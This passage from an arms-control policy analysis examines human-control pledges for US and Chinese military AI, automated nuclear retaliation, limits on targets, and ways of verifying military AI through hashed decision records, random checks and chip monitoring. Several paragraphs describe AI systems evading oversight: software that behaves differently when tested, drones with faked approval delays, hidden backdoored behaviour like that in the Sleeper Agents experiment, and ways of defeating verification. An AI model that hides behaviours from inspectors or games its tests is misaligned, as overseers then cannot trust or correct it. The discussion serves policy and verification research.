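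On the day they met, Trump and Xi joined Vladimir Putin in a four-point written declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and planned talks on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. Lack of time therefore does not fully explain why the understanding on human involvement was not put in writing. It rests on the word of one official, the Treasury secretary, who cannot give orders to the armed forces.

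### Where a human must decide

In a hypothetical operation, A's navy sets out to destroy 200 missile launchers and radars along B's coast. Software warns A that B is about to fire on its ships, then helps select the targets. A commander approves the plan, drones carry out the strikes, and B retaliates. The table shows whether each pledge would require a person to make the decision or at least take part in it.

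| Stage | Lima statement, 2024 | Bessent: "any military decisions" | Bessent: launching a "major" operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | No | Unclear, since a warning is not itself a decision | No |
| Target selection | No | Yes | No |
| Approval of the plan | Only if it uses nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Each strike | Only if it is nuclear | Yes | No |
| Retaliation | Only if it is nuclear | Yes | Only if it is "major" |

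At the warning stage, human control means that someone can check the alarm against other evidence before acting on it. No wording shared by the United States and China clearly requires this. The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons, because a long-range missile arrives in about half an hour and the leader has only part of that time to decide.

Target selection can settle the most important question in an operation, which is whether to threaten B's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If B has similar missiles, a list of "coastal launchers" may include part of its nuclear force, and whoever chooses the software's categories may decide to threaten that force without realizing it. Someone who understands this danger has to review the list. They also need to know which targets the software left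 out, because a reviewer who sees only the 200 selected targets cannot tell whether there was a safer way to do the job.

The commander then chooses among plans that the software has helped to write. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that the capacity to decide in such cases is distributed between people and AI and emerges from their interaction, so looking at either alone will not explain it. This makes the claim that "a human decided" hard to interpret. If a commander picks one of three plans after the software has discarded a fourth, discarding that plan may have affected the outcome more than the commander's choice did.

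A threshold such as "major" works worst for retaliation. If A's systems answer each hit with a slightly larger strike, each reply might look too small to be a major operation, but the exchange can still become one within minutes, as in the earlier example of 10 percent increases.

### Approving an operation or every strike

If the commander approves the whole operation once, a person has authorized every strike, but the information behind that approval becomes outdated as the drones fly. Suppose that 2 percent of the 200 targets become wrong to strike in the meantime, because an ambulance has parked beside a launcher or a crew has surrendered. The drones would then make four wrong strikes. An officer who checked every strike and caught three out of four mistakes would reduce that to one.

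An officer who spent ten minutes checking each of 200 targets would need more than 33 hours. At 20 seconds each, the checks would take 67 minutes, but the officer could do little more than confirm that the software had picked something. If such checks caught only one mistake in four, three of every four wrong strikes would still go ahead with human approval.

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that intelligence officers using a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza had often spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, they had full authority to reject a target but lacked the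 time and information to decide whether they should. Automation bias would make them even less likely to reject one.

Approving every strike also requires a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. A drone that loses contact must either abandon the strike or carry it out without permission. CNAS (2021) describes a worry among Chinese and American scholars that combat may become too fast for people to follow and that militaries will hand control to machines. Kitsch Liao told VOA that the PLA wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries. He thinks that, without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

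But a single approval for the whole operation removes an existing protection, which is that subordinates can refuse some orders. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, points out that one bad order seldom leads to catastrophe today because the officers and soldiers who would carry it out can refuse in narrow circumstances, such as when it is illegal. If autonomous systems replace them, a hacker or a reckless commander at the top might control the whole force. One person would still be enough to satisfy a pledge that "a human" must be involved.

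Torges looks to nuclear forces for remedies. Commanders have good reason to adopt some, such as codes that prove an order is genuine, because these protect their control. They tend to resist a requirement for two people to agree, because it limits their control. A promise to a rival could help here by giving the government an outside reason to accept such a limit.

A workable rule would probably require more than one approval but fewer than 200. The commander could approve the plan for a fixed area and period, as the American directive on autonomous weapons already requires in part. The drones would then need fresh approval to attack anything near a nuclear site, outside the area, or in response to an enemy strike. Officers would have perhaps a dozen hard cases to study instead of 200 routine ones. But the rule depends on software recognizing the hard cases, and a drone that mistakes a nuclear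 missile for a conventional one would not request the fresh approval.

### The argument for automatic retaliation

Some strategists have argued for deliberately letting machines order retaliation if a surprise attack kills a country's leaders. Such a system would remove any hope an enemy might have of escaping punishment by killing them.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that newer missiles were leaving American presidents too little time to respond to an attack. They proposed that the United States develop an automated, AI-based system that would detect an attack and respond according to choices the president had made in advance. Their title refers to a Soviet system, officially called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985.

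According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation and rejected it. They instead built one that commanders would switch on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

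Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union less likely to start a war by mistake. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow his death had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. This is the best argument for such systems, and it applies most to a country whose leaders and missiles are vulnerable. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American arms control officials, discusses why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

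The United States relies largely on its submarines, whose crews could retaliate even if Washington were destroyed. Suppose human commanders would retaliate after 90 percent of surprise attacks and a machine would raise that to 99 percent. Few leaders who would be deterred by a 99 percent chance of retaliation would attack at 90 percent. If the machine also had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of firing by mistake, the chance over 30 years would be about 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but a country with secure submarines gains little deterrence from the machine and adds a new way for a nuclear war to start.

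Deterrence also works only if the enemy knows about the system. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have deterred the Americans. A publicly announced system would be a target for hackers, and an apology or a ceasefire could not stop it once it had begun. Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's AI center and wanted the armed forces to use much more AI, said in 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hesitate to use it.

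The Lima statement would rule out a fully automatic system if both sides kept to it. Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, would probably comply, because officers in the bunker would make the final decision. But they would have only a few minutes, no contact with their superiors and little evidence beyond the system's own sensor data. If that counts as human control, the statement permits a great deal of automation.

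### Proposed limits on targets

A different approach is to restrict what AI may attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who also wants an AI hotline, proposed such limits in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. Both take part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. AsiaOne reports that neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas.

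Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command and control. This includes the sensors, communications, people and procedures a government uses to detect a nuclear attack and to order one. She would apply the same rule to attacks on strategically important infrastructure, because the victim might mistake a malfunction in either case for an ordered attack.

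Jiang would ban AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control."

Sisson's and Jiang's proposals would have nearly the same effect on nuclear command. Both would forbid an AI agent to attack a nuclear command network on its own but would still allow a president to order the attack. They may differ more on civilian infrastructure. Under Sisson's rule, a person could order an AI-enabled attack on a power grid. If Jiang's protections cover attacks that people order as well as autonomous ones, he is asking for a real limit on war, which both militaries would find much harder to accept.

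Jiang also puts more weight on definitions. He fears that both countries could use identical words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that each team in the unofficial talks took the more modest step of writing its own glossary, so that the other would know what it meant. His fear has some basis. China's 2022 proposal at the UN would have exempted any weapon that its operators could switch off, while the American directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment." Both governments could sincerely say that the same drone was under human control and mean different things. Negotiating a single definition would expose that difference, but it might also prevent the two countries from reaching any agreement.

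A limit on targets is easier to keep if both sides know where the targets are. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. No attack on a listed site has been confirmed, despite several armed conflicts. But nuclear installations do not move, and neither country wants radioactive fallout on its border.

Nuclear command systems are harder to separate from other targets. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment warned in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that countries use many of the same satellites, radars and communications for nuclear and conventional war. An attacker might blind a radar to protect its aircraft, and the victim might think that a nuclear strike was coming. Countries also will not want to publish a list of their most important networks. One answer is to bar AI agents from entering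 a military network unless a person has good reason to think the network has no nuclear role. A military planning a cyber campaign would probably object, because this rule would also protect many networks that serve only conventional forces.

Neither ban would cover spying, so the AI agent in the earlier example would not have broken either one by copying files from a Chinese radar network. A ban on all network entry that no human ordered would deal with that case better.

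Experience with civilian infrastructure is discouraging. In 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that states should not use cyber operations to intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. In February 2024, American agencies said Chinese state hackers had been inside some American networks in sectors such as energy and water for at least five years, so that they could disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. China denies this. Even if the Americans are right, the hackers may not have broken the 2015 rule, because they had not yet damaged anything.

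### What an unverified pledge is worth

In 1998 the United States and China agreed not to aim their strategic nuclear missiles at each other, a promise that neither could check. The United States and Russia had made a similar agreement in 1994. Crews can restore the old targets within minutes, so the 1998 agreement did nothing to prevent a deliberate attack. But the United States did aim its land-based missiles at the open ocean, which would make an accidental launch less deadly.

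A pledge on AI could have similar effects. It might lead a military to order crews never to leave a certain mode switched on, to train officers to reject a recommendation, or to buy launch software that cannot proceed without a person. It would also help cautious officials inside each government, who could point to a president's promise when a program manager wanted to remove a check. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) treats human control as an emerging norm. A promise becomes more awkward to abandon when governments keep repeating it.

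The nuclear promises probably changed little at first, because leaders already didn't want to let software start a nuclear war. Scharre and Depp say that at the Pentagon, AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence and office work. This matches version (b) of the payoff example, in which each side gains by taking the step whatever the other does. The promises may matter more later, if better AI or a more vulnerable arsenal makes automation tempting.

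The Shenzhen understanding is more demanding because both militaries want speed in ordinary operations, but it is still too vague to have much effect. An engineer could not tell from it which part of a drone to change. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. For a nuclear warning, these might include a second kind of sensor and a named officer with the right to reject the alarm. For conventional strikes, they might include a limit on how many targets one person may approve in an hour.

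A vague pledge can also do harm. If Beijing believes that an American officer approves every strike, it will assume that a stray strike was ordered. Washington's claim that the software failed would then sound like either a lie or an admission that it had broken its promise. The governments could reduce this risk by stating which weapons may fire without a person approving each use, such as ship defenses against incoming missiles. The pledge would be less impressive, but the other side would have a better idea of what a mistake might look like.

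## Verifying what a rival's military AI does

A government can make a clear pledge and secretly break it. American and Soviet officials could catch many violations of their missile treaties with photographs, but the most important facts about a military AI system are in its software, which photographs do not show.

### Counting missiles and inspecting software

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of land-based launchers for long-range missiles. Each side checked the other's silos with satellite photographs rather than inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A silo takes months to build and never moves, so a country that wanted more had to dig them in view of those satellites. Later treaties added inspectors. New START allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, and every missile had its own identification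 number.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, including the Soviet SS-20, but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that the two had different warhead configurations, so experts built a device that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Any trained physicist could check the result. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside trained networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept, let alone a foreign general.

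A drone that waits for an officer's permission to fire can be physically identical to one that does not. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that only the control software differs, and that a military could load another version soon after inspectors left. Cheating is also much easier than it was with missiles, because a country that already has 2,000 remotely controlled drones might need only one update to make all of them autonomous.

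Inspectors could not verify what a rival's military AI does by reading its code, and few militaries would let them read it. The code could show how a drone recognizes targets and what confuses it, which an enemy needs to know to defeat the drone.

### When inspection helps the enemy

States spent about 2.2 percent of the world's economic output on their militaries in 2016. Rivals seldom agree to arm less, although doing so could often save them money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere at any time because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war, such as where a base is weakest. Such open access could remove the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation for why arms control is rare. An agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating without making the inspected side unsafe, and sometimes no level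 of inspection does both.

Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, secret arming does not pay as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects a program that has not yet succeeded. The program costs k and would gain the cheating state G if it succeeded. S is the largest reward the watching state could offer for compliance. The cheating state loses this reward if the program is detected or if it succeeds, since success reveals the new weapon.

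Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 20 percent. The chance of detection, τ, then has to be at least 62.5 percent. If satellites and spies already provide 70 percent, the two states can make an agreement without inspectors. If they provide only 30 percent, inspectors have to raise τ to at least 62.5 percent. But no agreement is possible if any inspections that raised τ above 50 percent would also reveal enough for the watching state to prefer attacking.

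Faster cheating makes this harder. If λ rises to 25 percent, the required chance of detection rises to about 87 percent. Software is a difficult case because a military can change it quickly and outsiders can't easily observe it. Coe and Vaynman expect limits on cyber weapons to be harder to monitor without inspectors than limits on warships, which are large and look different from civilian vessels.

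Iraq's government had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. He had some reason to fear this, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The inspections never convinced the US government that the programs had ended for good, and its doubts contributed to the 2003 invasion.

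If China or the United States refused to let the other inspect its military software, that would be poor evidence of cheating, because neither military would want a rival near its classified targeting systems. China may have more to lose from inspections, since Coe and Vaynman expect them to be more dangerous for a state that controls its press and keeps more of its affairs secret.

The tradeoff depends on politics as well as technology. Coe and Vaynman describe two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles and argue that the later one succeeded because the two sides had changed their views of how dangerous inspections would be. In a later book, summarized in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by political change inside a country can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power fits that account. A new leader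 in Washington or Beijing could change how much each side fears being inspected, even though a drone's code would be no easier to inspect.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 weapons technologies to see why states managed to limit some and not others. They considered how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need to examine the technology more closely, which reveals many unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used.

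Naval treaties in 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspectors, because heavy guns and armor made warships easy to recognize. The purpose of a nuclear plant is harder to identify, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear plants are mostly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so governments could let inspectors in without exposing much else.

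Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for the worst combination, a widespread technology whose military and civilian uses look alike. The zone contains drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. Of these, only biotechnology has a major arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance.

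Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964, American officials wanted inspectors at Soviet space-launch sites as part of a proposed missile freeze, because the Soviets used the same boosters and launch facilities for space flights and missiles. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American intelligence could therefore distinguish them, and the United States dropped the demand. There is no sign that military and civilian AI are diverging in this way, and armed forces are adopting commercial models.

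Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges," which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, because they left out anything that only improves other weapons. The dead zone also contains just five cases, and in some of them governments had other reasons to reject limits. Their reasoning is still convincing for a general limit on military AI, because an inspector would need access to the code, but less so for narrow rules about what a machine does in public. They recommend such rules, while acknowledging that a state would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

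### What a rival could check

The table lists six kinds of evidence about a military AI system, from the easiest to obtain to the hardest.

| Evidence | What the rival sees | What it proves | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public doctrine | Published rules and policies | What the government says its forces should do | Secret orders and exceptions |
| Observed conduct | Distance, speed and timing | Whether a system kept a rule on that occasion | Behaving well until a war begins |
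| Witnessed tests | Performance in staged conditions | That one version can behave as promised | Loading different software afterwards |
| Physical features | Weapon mounts, antennas and size | What the platform can carry, and whether it can receive orders | Putting new code in the same body |
| Decision records | What an officer saw and did before a strike | That the system recorded an approval in time | Faking the approval, or leaving some weapons out |
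| Software | Code and trained models | How the inspected copy behaves in the cases tried | Showing a different copy, or hiding a behavior |

Doctrine alone is weak evidence, but a rival can compare it with other documents. For example, the Chinese procurement requests that Georgetown researchers read show more about what the PLA wants than China's position papers do. Published rules also give an official who knows of a violation something definite to report.

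A system's behavior is more informative because some actions are too fast for a person to have controlled. Altmann suggests watching for reactions that leave no time for a human decision, and for swarms that split into more independent groups than the available operators could control. Suppose a swarm hits 100 separate targets in one minute and an officer needs 20 seconds to approve each. One officer could approve three, so the attack would need 34 officers working at once. If the control station has room for only six, the swarm probably hit some targets without an officer's approval.

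But the six officers might have approved all 100 targets before launch. A military could also program a delay into its drones so that they seem to be waiting for a person's approval. It would lose the advantage of speed in peacetime but could remove the delay when war began.

Witnessed tests have a similar flaw, because a system can be built to behave differently when it is tested. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. A military inspector cannot easily do the same, because the conditions that matter occur in combat.

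Physical features are useful when they limit what a weapon can do. In the early 1980s, the US Air Force added curved fairings to the wings of B-52 bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could distinguish them from other B-52s. A drone's antenna is less helpful, because a drone with a good antenna may still operate autonomously. A long-range drone that cannot receive signals must do so once it is out of sight.

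A ban on all armed drones would be much simpler to verify, since inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings. Altmann would prefer this, but thinks it is too late because around 40 countries already have armed drones and won't give them up soon.

If a military handed over its software, inspectors could search ordinary code for an autonomous firing mode. This would be much harder with a trained model, which could contain hidden behavior like the models in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. Inspectors would also need to know that every drone runs the copy they examined. A chip can report which software it is running, but inspectors would then have to trust the chip.

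### Sealed records of decisions

Even if nobody can prove in advance that a drone will wait for an order, inspectors can check afterwards whether it did. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to do this without showing a rival the evidence during a war. Gubrud and Altmann belong to a group of scientists that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, so they have an interest in showing that verification is possible, but others can check their method.

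Suppose an officer in A's military orders a drone to strike a radar. The control station records the images on the officer's screen, a video of the officer's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the officer and the responsible commander. A device then computes a hash of the record, a short code that would come out different if even one pixel of the video were altered. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the code.

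A keeps the record, and the hash and the time of the order go into what Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open to examination. The control station also sends the hash to a second glass box on the drone, which records when the weapon fired. The order must be timed before the firing. If the hash reached the drone, the station and the drone must have been in contact. Inspectors from a treaty organization collect the hashes during regular visits, or A sends them over a secure line.

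Months later, B claims that no human approved the strike. A gives the inspectors the original record, and they compute its hash again. If the result matches the hash they already hold, A has not changed the record since depositing that hash.

A matching hash does not show that the recorded events were real. The state being inspected could have staged the video or let software issue the officer's command. But it would have had to prepare the fake before it knew which strikes anyone would question, which is harder than forging one file after a complaint. Software that generates realistic video is making such advance fakery easier. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command.

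A could also withhold the hash of its record of an embarrassing strike. One remedy is to include each record's hash in the next record, so that removing a record later would break the chain. A weapon that never created records would still leave no gap.

In the 2024 version, Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons, because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks. Drones that destroy themselves on impact would have to send their data to the control station first. He says the devices still need development and testing, and that researchers should systematically study ways to cheat.

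The method also assumes an international treaty organization, which the United States and China do not have. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes as part of a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists. Direct exchange between the two militaries would be riskier, because each could tell from the number and timing of the hashes how often the other was attacking. A military could hide the number by depositing one combined hash each day.

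The delay before inspection is a bigger limitation. Altmann expects inspectors to wait months, though probably not much longer than a year, so that the records no longer help anyone on the battlefield. A government deciding whether to retaliate cannot wait that long. A could open a record early to calm a crisis. Finding a genuine approval would be good evidence that A ordered the strike, but finding none would be weak evidence of an accident, because a government planning to deny an attack could arrange for the record to contain no order.

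### Random checks and what they miss

Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of opening every one. If 2 percent of the records are false and an inspector who opens a false record can recognize it, 100 random checks have about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. Reaching 95 percent takes 149 checks.

These figures fall quickly if the cheating is rarer or harder to recognize. If inspectors can spot only half of the false records, 100 checks find at least one about 63 percent of the time. If just one record in 1,000 is false, 100 checks have about a 10 percent chance of finding one, even when inspectors recognize every fake. Random checks are therefore good at catching repeated cheating but likely to miss a single false record, even if it concerns the most important strike. Altmann would also let inspectors request the records of specific events if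 they had doubts.

Random checks of registered weapons can't find a weapon that is missing from the list, no matter how many are done. If state A has 500 registered drones that follow the rules and 50 unregistered ones that don't, checks of the registered drones will find nothing wrong. The registered drones may also have an autonomous mode that A is saving for a war, in which case every record will be genuine until A uses that mode.

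Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that inspections of bases and factories, together with national intelligence, should reveal any violation large enough to pose a serious strategic threat. They also expect effective autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which is difficult to hide on a large scale. This is plausible for a new kind of swarm with thousands of drones, but much less so for an autonomous mode added to drones that already fly legally, because engineers can do much of the testing in simulation or with an officer nominally in charge.

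The records also cannot show whether the officer thought about the decision. An officer who approves 200 targets without looking at them still produces 200 accurate records. Gubrud and Altmann saw part of this problem in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which relied on a human to "select" targets but did not explain whether the operator had to pick out each one or could simply say "Go." They would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. This demanding rule would exclude much of the AI-assisted targeting that the United States now uses.

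Time stamps would reveal some careless approvals. Inspectors who saw that an officer had approved one target every 20 seconds for an hour would have good reason to doubt that the officer had checked them. The two governments could agree on a minimum time for each decision, but an officer could wait out that time without examining the image.

### Monitoring chips and computing power

Other proposals would check computers in data centers instead of weapons. Companies train the largest AI models for months on thousands of specialized chips, in buildings that need enormous amounts of electricity. These buildings take a long time to build and are hard to hide, which makes them more like missile silos than a drone's software is.

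*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed overview. It divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and checking that no large-scale computing went undeclared. It describes six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each could reveal violations without the others, so a state that cheated would have to defeat all six.

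Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technical methods do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them. Their working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, includes military limits among the rules that such methods might check, but it covers only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months.

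*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that taps the network connections of a group of AI chips. The device would capture traffic for later checks without requiring either country to trust the other's processors. The design is schematic, so whether it could withstand a determined intelligence service is unknown.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends it a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless another device answers in its place. The method does not reveal what the chip is computing.

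Electricity use gives a rough clue about whether a rival is training AI, because large training runs draw a lot of power for a long time. But climate simulations and financial modeling can do the same, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that power readings cannot identify AI training without other evidence.

Researchers disagree about how easily a state could hide a data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, expects that intelligence agencies already know where most large ones are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers rogue data centers hard to find and recommends tracking the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) takes a reasonable middle position, that inspectors would very likely know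 about large clusters but might miss small secret ones. Tracking chips would be easier if they all came from a few factories outside both countries, but China is expanding its own production.

The hardest problem may be trusting the monitoring equipment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that hardware monitoring was unproven at scale, and that a well-resourced attacker might compromise some versions and obtain sensitive information. American and Chinese intelligence services both have such resources. Pakistan suspected that American nuclear locks might contain a kill switch, and China would have at least as much reason to distrust an American sensor in one of its military data centers.

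*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that two states that cannot trust the monitoring could, as a last resort, turn off their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. Confirming that a computer is off is much easier than establishing what a running one is doing. But the owners would lose everything the chips could earn, so governments would probably accept this only if they thought the danger was extreme.

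Detecting a violation also does not guarantee a response. NIPP (2026), an American think tank that is skeptical of arms control, complains that Washington usually hesitates to act against violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. For example, the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. But patience has sometimes worked. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Washington protested for years without leaving the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviets admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

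### Why small models on drones escape these controls

A drone can recognize vehicles with a much smaller model than the ones in these proposals. Suppose its makers train a small image-recognition network by going through a million pictures 100 times. Processing each picture once takes about 100 billion operations, so the training takes about 10¹⁹ operations. That is about a millionth of the 10²⁵ operations that European Union law uses as a threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks.

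One high-end AI chip that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could finish this training in about nine hours. A gaming card a tenth as fast would take about four days. These figures are rough, but even a model 100 times more demanding would stay far below the threshold. An agreement could lower the threshold to 10¹⁹ operations, but it would also cover university students and companies that sort vegetables.

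Running the finished model takes even less equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews ways to verify and enforce limits on specialized AI chips, but not on consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. That scope makes sense for agreements about the largest models, but a military could use ordinary hardware to build and fly an autonomous drone.

Controls on large models would be more effective for planning software and cyber agents, which often depend on such models. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the amount of computing used may be a better indicator of particular risks in military AI than in AI generally, and they propose research to test this. Based on the calculation above, this is unlikely for target recognition but more plausible for systems that plan operations or search for weaknesses in enemy networks.

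Monitoring would mostly cover how models are trained, not how militaries use them. An inspector watching Claude's training could have confirmed how much computing power it used without learning that the Pentagon would put the model into the Maven Smart System. China could likewise put an existing model on a classified network, and limits on future training would not affect that copy.

### Agreements that can do without verification

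Some treaties have lasted without any system for checking compliance. Gubrud and Altmann mention bans on expanding bullets, weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and lasers designed to blind people. States usually respect these bans, but few armies thought such weapons would win them a war. Autonomous weapons are much more attractive to armies, so these bans give limited reason for optimism.

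The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a harder test because poison gas had real military value. The protocol banned the use of gas in war, and many countries kept large stocks. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, but Germany and Britain did not use it against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Each would have noticed an attack and could have retaliated with gas. An unverified rule is more likely to hold if the victim can see a violation and respond.

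Rules for encounters between drones and ships partly meet this condition, since a crew can see how close a drone comes. A promise to keep AI agents out of nuclear command networks meets it less well, because the network's owner may not notice an agent or be able to prove who sent it.

Agreements also need little verification when neither side wants to cheat. This is true of a shared signal for drones that have lost contact with their operators and, for now, of the pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks notes that the US-China AI dialogue and incident channel have no verification or enforcement. That is not a serious defect, because neither measure requires giving up a weapon. A greater risk, which War on the Rocks also mentions, is that negotiating such measures becomes an end in itself.

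Verification matters much more for a general ban on autonomous firing, a required amount of testing or a rule that a person must approve every conventional strike. Each would require a military to give up speed, and a rival that secretly kept its speed could gain an advantage in battle. The same would apply to the understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen if it ever became a precise rule. Sealed records could provide some of the evidence, and either military could start keeping them without an agreement, since they would also help its own investigators find out why a weapon had fired.
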